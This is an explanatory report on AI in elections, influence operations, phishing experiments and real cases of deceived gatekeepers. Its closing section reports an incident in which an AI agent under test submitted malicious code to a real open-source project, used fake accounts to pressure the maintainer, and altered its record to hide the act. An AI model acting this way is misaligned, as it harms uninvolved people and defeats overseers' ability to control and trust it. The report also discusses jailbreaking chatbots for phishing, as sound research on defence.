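The number of conversations is a poor measure of votes gained, since possibly only a few of the people who reply change their minds. But the campaign also learns what everyone who replied cares about, which may be more useful because it can draw on this in later messages.

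Campaigns could measure the effect on turnout themselves. US states record who voted, though not for whom, so a campaign could text a random half of its list and compare turnout in the two halves.

### Voters who consult chatbots

A voter in Los Angeles County photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but directed her to some sources when she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups. In West Virginia, a graphic designer spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT.

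Stories like these don't show how common the practice is. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and 42 percent of those users searched for information with them. That is about a fifth of all adults, but it includes searches on any subject.

Anthropic has published more specific figures for its own chatbot. In the table, the row for April and May comes from Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's public data. The September rows come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), and the last two rows come from Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

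| Period in 2026 | Subject | Share of US Claude conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April and May | Politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| One week in September | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| The same week | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| The same week | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| The same week | Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% |
| Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
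| Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

The spring figure is much lower than September's 5.75 percent mainly because it covers a narrower category. The two smallest figures are imprecise because they represent so few conversations. Anthropic sampled 250,000 conversations, so 0.01 percent is at most about 25 of them, and 0.002 percent is at most about five.

These are also shares of conversations, not of people. If someone has 20 conversations in a week and each has a 0.51 percent chance of being about elections, the chance that at least one is about elections is nearly 10 percent (1 − 0.9949^20).

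Elections cause some of this use. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held them later. The share of political conversations rose by about 20 percent more in the states with May primaries, while related subjects such as geopolitics showed no similar rise. By Election Day, the share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times its September level. Election-related activity reached just over 1 percent of use in the weeks before the 2024 US vote, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*, though that figure covers a longer period and more of the company's products.

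Most people wanted information. In September, only about 2 percent of conversations about elections asked whom or what to vote for, and in the spring data 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Few voters know much about these, and persuasion experiments have generally found larger effects on unfamiliar questions. Any influence chatbots have may therefore be concentrated in contests that get little attention.

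Chatbots can also influence voters by agreeing with them. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces the way a person already leans. The person would then become more confident without having learned much.

### Wrong answers and reluctant recommendations

A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting without changing their views. For the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, gives the results for October. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9 percent were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing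 a deadline.

Error rates varied widely between chatbots. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the testers had done some of the testing through an interface for programmers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from this interface with those on the website and found them similar.

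It is unclear how many people lost a vote this way. Some probably checked the answer elsewhere, and if errors affect both parties' supporters equally, they reduce turnout without changing the margin. Such errors are also easier to fix than bias, because the correct answer can be looked up. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), for example, describes adding data compiled with state and local election officials to ChatGPT.

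NPR also asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be "in a hurry", every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. None gave one to the independent. This looks more like matching candidates to a voter's stated views than persuasion, though a test with three invented voters can't rule out subtler bias.

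### Efforts to change what chatbots say

If voters rely on chatbots, campaigns have a reason to influence the chatbots too. Bot Mutiny reports that campaigns and influence operations are writing material for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. The Philadelphia Inquirer also describes strategists who publish in formats that chatbots are more likely to use.

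The method should work best where chatbots can find few other sources. A chatbot can draw on thousands of articles about a presidential candidate, but it may find only four pages about a candidate for county judge, two of them from the candidate's own campaign. The Dewey Square study also found that chatbots generally turned to less trustworthy sources when questions repeated opponents' criticisms of a candidate. A campaign could exploit this by starting a rumour and publishing pages that seem to confirm it. It is unknown whether any of this has changed how anyone voted.

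Politicians have also pressured AI companies directly. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded that four companies explain why chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. That month, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Such pressure might lead companies to remove a real bias, or make them afraid to let their chatbots criticise whoever is in power.

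A company can change its own chatbot within minutes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies on Elon Musk's social network X. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish the prompts in future.

The episode shows how much reach a few lines of instructions can have. An influence operation may spend months building an audience for its fake accounts, whereas the person who edited Grok's prompt had one immediately. But nobody measured whether readers believed the claims. The irrelevance of the replies probably made them less convincing and certainly made them easy to spot.

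### Russian and Iranian operations

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how both hid behind seemingly independent people and organisations.

The Russian group appears to have secretly controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The center's local employees apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing who they were working for. The group mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and, under their names, offered editors articles about the war between the United States and Iran.

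| Activity | Use of AI | Audience | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian fake recordings about Bolivia and Ecuador | Helped write scripts | Wide enough to draw fact-checks and official denials | Effect on opinion unknown |
| Russian email to schools in Peru, posing as an education authority | Operators described the hoax in reports written with ChatGPT | Schools, then newspapers in Peru and Poland | At least one school event, and a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament |
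| Iranian articles | Improved articles and pitches to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | Editors published them; effect on readers unknown |
| Iranian social media comments | Wrote them in batches | Few likes, views or replies | None visible |

OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. It gave the Russian operation a 5, the Iranian articles a 4 and the Iranian comments a 2. Few earlier campaigns had scored above 2 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

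The scale measures how far a message spreads, for instance from social media to newspapers and politicians, but not whether anyone believed it. In one of the fake recordings, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government's denial raises the operation's rating, even if everyone who heard the rumour believed the denial.

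The high rating is also weak evidence of AI's persuasive power. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a small part of their work. The operators took credit in these reports for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against taking their claims at face value.

AI seems to have helped the Iranians more. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it produced language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). He thinks an operation like this would have struggled to produce such language a few years earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that Chinese operators had used a similar method in Latin America, where mainstream outlets published their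 long anti-American articles in Spanish.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). This fits the view that influence operations have more trouble finding readers than producing text. But it doesn't refute the theory of fabricated consensus, because a batch of comments is much less sophisticated than an AI swarm.

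Few studies have tested how people respond to AI-written material from a real operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examined a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. The site began using AI to write its articles in 2023, and then published more of them on a wider range of subjects. Participants in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI had apparently increased output without reducing persuasiveness, but the experiment did not test people who had come across the site themselves.

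### Which operations become public

Most operations OpenAI has reported seem to have achieved little. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns and finds no evidence that either spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. But skilful operations may be harder to catch, so the reported cases don't show that most operations fail.

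Suppose there are 100 influence operations, 80 clumsy and 20 skilful. If investigators catch half of the clumsy ones and a tenth of the skilful ones, they will find 40 clumsy operations and two skilful ones. About 5 percent of the cases they publish will be skilful, although the true share is 20 percent.

The Russian operators were careless. Linvill thinks their use of ChatGPT to save work on their reports helped OpenAI catch them. A group that ran an open model on its own computers would leave no such record with an AI company.

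Each AI company also sees only part of an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that operators may use different AI models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation that used Claude to decide when more than 100 fake accounts should comment on, like or share posts. OpenAI (2025) linked the operation to a group it had already banned, so one company's ban had not stopped the group.

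A chatbot's refusal may do little to stop an influence operation. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. But the same person had asked it to edit status reports, which pointed to a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

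Companies also choose which cases to publish. They have much more reason to announce that they caught a hostile government than that their model made a campaign more effective or that a large customer was behind it. Lawful persuasion by a domestic party may not appear in these reports, even if it reaches far more people.

The most successful operations, however, may be easier to find than moderately successful ones, because an operation that fools a newspaper or provokes a government denial attracts investigators. The published cases therefore show what some influence operations have done, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often such operations succeed.

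### Letters and comments to officials

Legislators and public agencies invite people to write to them and use the messages to judge what the public wants. An operator who can fake those messages can mislead officials about public opinion without persuading the public.

In a 2020 experiment described in *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023), Kreps and Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to some 7,200 US state legislators. They chose at random whether each email was one written by a human or by GPT-3. On three issues, legislators replied about equally often to both. On the other three, the reply rate for AI-written emails was only about 2 percentage points lower on average.

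This is good evidence that AI-written letters could pass as real ones even before ChatGPT existed. It is weaker evidence of influence, because a reply doesn't show that a legislator will vote differently, and many legislators' offices answer almost any polite letter, often with a standard text. Offices may also have become more suspicious since 2020, although AI's writing has improved too.

Public consultations seem similarly exposed. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, Weiss (2019) describes submitting 1,001 AI-written comments on Idaho's proposed change to Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. They made up 55 percent of all comments, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew them so that they would not affect the decision.

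In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that more than 20,000 comments against the rules had come through an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. When the agency contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. The vote was close enough for the comments to have mattered, but the gas industry and others had also lobbied against the rules, and the board might have rejected the rules anyway.

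US federal agencies have to consider the substance of public comments and respond to significant points, not count comments like votes, so a thousand copies of the same letter need only one answer. AI makes this harder because it can turn one objection into a thousand differently worded comments, some with invented studies or personal stories. Someone at the agency has to read all of them, even if no official is fooled.

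Rejecting every comment that seems AI-written would be a poor solution because it would exclude people such as a tenant who struggles with formal English and uses a chatbot to describe a real problem with her landlord. An agency most needs to know whether a comment expresses a real person's views. It could ask for proof of identity, but this would also deter some honest people, such as employees who want to criticise their own industry.

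### Election results and the loss of trust

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, doubts that persuasive AI will swing elections soon. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he points out that people made similar claims about Cambridge Analytica's targeted advertising in 2016, and that later research largely debunked them. He argues that political views are hard to change, that people are sceptical of political messages, and that every message competes with many others for attention. He also expects people to discount chatbot claims they disagree with, as they already do with claims from politicians and newspapers they dislike.

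The midterms offer some support for this. Campaigns had access to persuasive chatbots but still had to get voters to answer a text message. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, even an assistant that people used regularly had almost no effect on their views when it argued covertly.

Others expect AI to have more influence. Schroeder and colleagues fear a fabricated consensus, which wouldn't require anyone to sit through an argument. According to Free Systems, even a small share of conversations could matter. Facebook's executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6 percent of what users saw, but many people still believed the platform could shape elections.

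Simon's point about scarce attention applies well to campaigns that push messages at people who didn't ask for them, but less well to a voter who photographs a ballot and asks a chatbot for help. That voter is already paying attention and probably doesn't see the answer as political advertising. So far, the companies behind the main chatbots mostly say they want to stay neutral. If one of them stopped trying to be neutral, or if campaigns learned to control the sources chatbots rely on, the difficulty of getting voters' attention would no longer be much protection.

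Simon is more worried about trust. Many people already dislike the use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations, and expect it to make these institutions worse. If voters come to think that AI has corrupted the news or rigged an election, they may lose trust in the news and in elections, even if they are mistaken. This harm doesn't depend on AI being persuasive, since even a failed influence operation could add to it by making the headlines.

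The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Surveys show that people expect AI to do damage, but trust in many institutions was low or falling before chatbots existed, and AI's contribution is hard to isolate. Some loss of trust may also be healthy. Given the results of the Dewey Square study, for example, a voter would be right to check a chatbot's answer about a registration deadline.

There is better evidence that politicians can exploit general suspicion. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in which politicians falsely dismissed real scandals as misinformation. The politicians regained some support when people had only read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may now be a weaker defence against a politician's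 lies.

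## Experiments on deceiving people who control access

Opinion experiments measure whether people accept an argument, but someone trying to deceive a person who controls access may not need an argument. A help-desk worker already believes that employees who forget their passwords should get new ones. A caller posing as an employee can rely on that belief and lie only about who they are and why they are asking.

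Personal information also matters more when the sender is impersonating someone. In the British experiments, personal details about the listener made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. But in a message that claims to come from a colleague, such details serve as evidence of identity, because an outsider isn't supposed to know them. Mistakes matter more too. Although a chatbot can still make a good case for a new tax after getting the listener's job title wrong, the same mistake makes a supposed colleague look like a fraud.

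Most experiments on this kind of deception use phishing, fraudulent messages meant to obtain information or access. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient. In a typical test, researchers send people a link to a harmless page and count how many click on it.

### AI-written and human-written phishing

In early tests, AI was worse at phishing than people. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 112 people, found click rates of 30 to 44 percent for emails by GPT-4 and 69 to 79 percent for emails people designed by hand.

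By the end of 2024, AI seemed to have caught up with human experts at phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent one email each to 101 people recruited around universities. Of those who received a generic phishing email, 12 percent clicked. Emails from human experts and from a fully automated AI system both reached 54 percent, and AI emails with some human editing reached 56 percent. The automated emails cost about four cents each, while researching and writing a similar email by hand took about 34 minutes.

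Each group had only about 25 people, however, so the margin of error for the difference between the AI and the experts is about 28 points in either direction. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each email to one person. The participants had signed up for a study in which they expected targeted marketing emails, so they may have been more willing to click than usual.

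For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them, or 11 percent, clicked on a link. The volunteers received 268 emails in total, so the click rate per email was about 4.5 percent.

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that none of the volunteers clicked on an email written by ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but this doesn't show that those chatbots are worse at phishing. Only 33 of the emails came from ChatGPT, and at the average click rate, that many would get no clicks about 22 percent of the time. The test shows that AI-written phishing can deceive older people, but it included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show whether AI-written phishing deceives more of them than ordinary phishing does.

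In the largest test of personalised AI phishing, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026).

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
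| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. The AI could tailor emails only to people with information about them online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. Among the first group, the generic emails had an average click rate of about 6 percent, so personalisation almost doubled the rate. For the third of people with the most information online, personalisation made hardly any difference. They clicked on 6.3 percent of the personalised emails and between 5 and 6 percent of the generic ones.

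The human expert was more than twice as successful as the AI but spent seven minutes on each email. If the expert's time costs $30 an hour, each click cost about $14. The AI's emails cost less than 3 cents each, or about 29 cents per click. An attacker who wants to reach one particular person might still prefer the expert, but one who only needs a click from any one of 3,000 employees would choose the AI.

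The AI models in this test were small open ones that the researchers ran on their own hardware. The researchers consider the results a lower bound, partly because commercial models did better in an informal trial and partly because staff had been warned to expect a phishing exercise. Nobody has published a comparable field test of the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether a skilled person would still beat them.

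In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working Americans to judge AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. Each additional level raised the odds of people saying they would click by 28 percent, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. That would turn a 20 percent chance into about 34 percent. Details that matched people's usual work made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones made them suspicious. The study measured only what people said they would do, and they knew the emails were fake.

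### From a click to a breach

A click is usually only one step towards a breach. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tracked several of these steps at a large university in Texas. Their emails appeared to come from inside the university and asked staff to enter information on a web page.

| Step | People | Share of recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
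| Received the email | 9,129 | 100% |
| Opened it | 4,591 | 50.3% |
| Clicked on the link | 1,052 | 11.5% |
| Entered information | 463 | 5.1% |

More than half of the people who clicked went no further. The 463 who gave away their passwords might still not have let an attacker in, because many organisations use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from the employee's phone. If this stopped nine out of ten attempts to use the stolen passwords, about 46 accounts would be exposed, or 0.5 percent of recipients. The attacker would then have to find an account with access to something valuable before the security team noticed.

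But some malicious links install software as soon as a person clicks, and some attackers trick people into handing over the code as well. A low rate gives little protection if attackers need only one compromised account, as the calculation for repeated attempts shows.

Whether a person or an AI had written the emails made little difference. Recipients entered information in response to 5.4 percent of the AI-written emails and 4.8 percent of the human-written ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The story in the email mattered much more. When the email seemed to come from the recipient's supervisor, 10.9 percent entered information, compared with 1.1 percent when an unfamiliar colleague offered them a job. The two emails also made different requests, so the apparent sender may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results are consistent with success depending mainly on a believable identity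 and a routine request, and much less on skilful writing.

### Cloned voices and live calls

AI can also clone a particular person's voice from recordings. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) tested in two ways whether people notice such clones. Some participants heard two voices and judged whether they belonged to the same person, without being told that some were AI-generated. Others heard one voice at a time and judged whether it was real. The researchers concluded that people are not good at detecting clones.

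Comparing two voices is the more relevant test for an assistant who knows the boss's voice. It matters less for a help-desk worker at a large company, who has never heard most callers before. A human impostor could already deceive that worker without imitating anyone's voice.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used short clips from invented scam calls, half read by people and half by AI. Listeners identified only 37.5 percent of the clips correctly, although guessing would have got about half right. They relied on pauses, filler words and signs of emotion, all of which AI voices can now reproduce. But the experiment had only 22 listeners, and the clips used just two human speakers and two AI voices, so other voices might have given a different result. The AI voices were also generic, not clones of people the listeners knew.

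A live caller is harder to deal with than an audio clip, because the caller can answer questions and apply pressure. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), participants played company staff and took phone calls from an AI. They had public and sensitive information about the company, and they didn't know that the callers were AI or what they wanted. According to Bhatti and colleagues, the AI obtained sensitive information at substantial rates.

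This shows that an AI can carry out such a call from start to finish, but the information was fictitious and nobody could lose a job by revealing it. Real employees might be more careful, or less careful at the end of a long shift. AI's lead over expert debaters depended on writing more text than they did, but an impostor on the phone may need only a few sentences.

### Training staff to spot fakes

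Many organisations train their staff to recognise phishing. A common method is to send simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation over eight months in 2023. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. The control group's click rate averaged about 13.8 percent across ten simulated phishing emails. The trained groups' average was 1.7 percentage points lower, so training prevented roughly one click in eight.

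The subject of the email had a far larger effect. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. This is also a reason to be cautious about experiments that compare one AI-written email with one human-written email on a different subject.

About 10 percent of employees clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once, so the clicks were not limited to a few careless people. Someone who ignores an email about a password may still click on one about a parking ticket.

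The training achieved so little partly because few people paid attention to it. More than half of the visits to the lessons ended within 10 seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with. The organisation's compulsory annual course didn't seem to help either, since people who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long ago.

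Other large studies of phishing training are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a 15-month trial at a company in which half of the employees saw a lesson if they clicked on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A later trial by some of the same researchers found a small benefit from training. But Ho and colleagues note that emails warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well, which suggests that the reminder mattered more than the lesson.

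Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to university staff between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that clicking and then seeing a lesson made people between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next email. This may be because people learned that clicking had no bad consequences. Lessons that appealed to emotion or explained how to report an email largely removed the effect. Because everyone who clicked got a lesson, the estimate depends on statistical adjustments and is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

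Training could still be useful if it gets more people to report suspicious emails. In the same data, staff reported 5.6 percent of the emails. At that rate, if 100 people receive the same email, at least one will almost certainly report it, and the security team can then delete the other copies. Finding the other emails is harder if AI writes a different one to each person, although they may still share a sender or a web address.

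These training trials didn't test AI-personalised phishing, but the German experiment gives some idea of how trained staff would cope with it. The university trained its employees regularly and had warned them about the exercise, yet about one in ten still clicked on the personalised AI emails.

### Checks that do not rely on spotting a fake

Calling back on a known number, or requiring a second approver, can protect an organisation even if nobody notices anything wrong.

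Another weakness of relying on staff to spot impostors is that most callers are genuine. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 callers to a help desk are impostors, and staff become suspicious of 80 percent of impostors and 10 percent of genuine callers. They will suspect eight impostors and 999 honest people. After so many false alarms, staff will probably learn to ignore their suspicions. A rule that applies to every caller avoids this problem and gives honest callers less reason to take offence.

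None of the experiments described here tested call-backs or second approvers, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning. As a rough comparison, if training prevents one deception in eight, a call-back rule that always works when followed would prevent more if staff followed it more than one time in eight. If they followed it nine times in ten, an attacker who would otherwise deceive 5 percent of staff would deceive 0.5 percent.

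The comparison may make the rule look more effective than it is, because attackers will try to talk people out of following it. A caller who claims to be the finance director might say that she is about to board a plane and can't take a return call. The clerk then has to decide whether to make an exception, and ordinary persuasion can again affect that decision. Staff can also follow a procedure badly, for example by calling the number in the suspicious email.

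Software can enforce some checks more strictly. Czybik and colleagues consider technical controls the most reliable protection, including multi-factor authentication and accounts limited to what each employee needs. They base this on how hard phishing is to detect, and their experiment didn't compare defences. A check can also come from outside the organisation. An 85-year-old retired doctor, one of the older volunteers who clicked, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

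A company could test a call-back rule much as Ho and colleagues tested training. It could introduce the rule in a random half of its offices, have testers ask every office to change a supplier's bank details, and count how many offices made the change. The testers would need to push for exceptions, as real attackers do. The company would also need to record how long the rule delayed genuine requests.

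## Reported cases of gatekeepers deceived or pressured

In real cases, attackers have persuaded gatekeepers to approve payments, reset passwords, hire impostors and hand over control of widely used software. AI was essential to some of these deceptions, but in some of the most serious there is no public evidence that the attackers used it.

### A payment approver at Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction. According to the South China Morning Post, it appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Over about a week, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, and Arup lost HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

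Fortune (2024) reports that he had been suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in the UK. If he had checked before the first transfer, he would probably have saved all the money.

Arup confirmed that the fraudsters used fake voices and images. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, says police believe the fraudsters made the video from public recordings of the company officer they impersonated. The video was pre-recorded, so the employee never had a real exchange with anyone on the screen. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by text message.

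AI provided a false identity, but it didn't have to answer questions or argue. A police inspector told The Standard that fraudsters like to pose as supervisors because subordinates tend not to interrupt them. They also pretend to be very busy so that victims don't ask for clarification.

The video probably mattered, since the employee doubted the message but then made the transfers. But criminals stole large sums with fake emails from executives long before deepfakes, so a convincing email and a phone call might also have worked.

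Hong Kong police advise people to ask a video caller to turn their head, or to confirm any request for money by phone. The head turn would have exposed a recording, but software that changes a caller's face live may pass that test. Calling a number the company already has on file works against both kinds of fake.

### Help desks at British retailers

In April 2025, attackers broke into the computer systems of two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks & Spencer, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had posed as a particular person whose details they knew, rather than simply asking for a new password, and that they had got in partly through an outside company. The Co-op told the committee that an attacker had impersonated an employee to get an account reset.

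Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and initially expected to lose about £300 million in profit. The Co-op lost about £206 million in sales, and the attackers copied the personal data of 6.5 million members.

The attackers got past checks that relied on what a caller knew. Anyone who has collected an employee's personal details can pass such a check, however alert the help-desk worker is. After the attacks, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to review how their help desks confirm identity before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with wide access.

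Neither retailer has said that the attackers used AI, and a US lawsuit suggests that they may not have needed it. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, suffered a major attack in 2023 and later sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, for $380 million. According to Clorox, a caller said that he didn't have a password, and the help desk gave him one without checking who he was. If that account is right, being more persuasive would not have helped the caller. Cognizant denies responsibility for the damage.

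### Recruiters and false remote workers

In 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that sells training against social engineering, hired a remote software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. By the company's account, he passed four video interviews. A background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real person.

KnowBe4 sent him a laptop, and someone began loading malicious software onto it as soon as it arrived. The company's security team noticed and cut off the laptop within about half an hour. KnowBe4 says it lost no data.

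Nobody had checked in person that the man KnowBe4 interviewed was the man named in the documents. The company later said it would make new employees show photo identification to collect their laptops. AI played a proven but limited part. The applicant had used it to alter a stock photograph for his application, but the interviewers spoke to a real man who looked like the picture.

Many companies never noticed that they had hired such workers. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who kept company laptops at her home in Arizona so that North Korean workers would seem to be in the United States. The scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. The workers usually did some work for these employers, but the employers had also given strangers access to their systems.

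There is better evidence that AI helps such workers keep their jobs. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to prepare for interviews and then to do the work. Some seemed unable to write code or professional English without it. Such help would let many more people take part in these schemes, but mainly by making them look competent. Anthropic could see only people who used its own product, so its report can't show how common this is.

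### Volunteers who maintain shared software

Many programs rely on free components that one or two volunteers maintain. These volunteers decide which changes to accept, so an attacker who deceives one of them may get malicious code onto a vast number of computers.

The best-known case involves XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools maintained by Lasse Collin. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. In 2022, other accounts, which investigators now think were fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and mentioned his long-term mental health problems. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, including the power to publish new versions.

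In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden back door, which could have let the attackers run commands on affected servers. Nobody else had to approve what Jia Tan published, and part of the malicious code was missing from the public copy that other developers were most likely to read. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the back door in March after noticing that logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux systems, so the known damage was small.

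There is no evidence that the attackers used AI, and the pressure on Collin came before the release of ChatGPT. The attackers invented several people, kept up the pretence for more than two years and nearly succeeded. AI might mainly reduce the work such an attack takes. One operator could try the same approach on a hundred projects at once, since AI can now write both the useful improvements and the complaints.

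### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, an AI agent tried a much faster and cruder version of this attack, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well seven AI models could hack by having each try to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the conditions were very different from ordinary use.

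During a test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 failed to reach the data by the permitted routes. It then found an open-source project that it believed a machine in the network used. The model submitted malicious code to the project, whose developers had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair", according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026).

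The maintainer refused the code. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the run ended because the model had used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process. The model was still pressing for approval when the run ended. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the test's 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's actions affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

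The setup partly explains this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The instructions also didn't forbid social engineering. But the model broke the limits of the test even in some runs where it had the information to solve the task properly.

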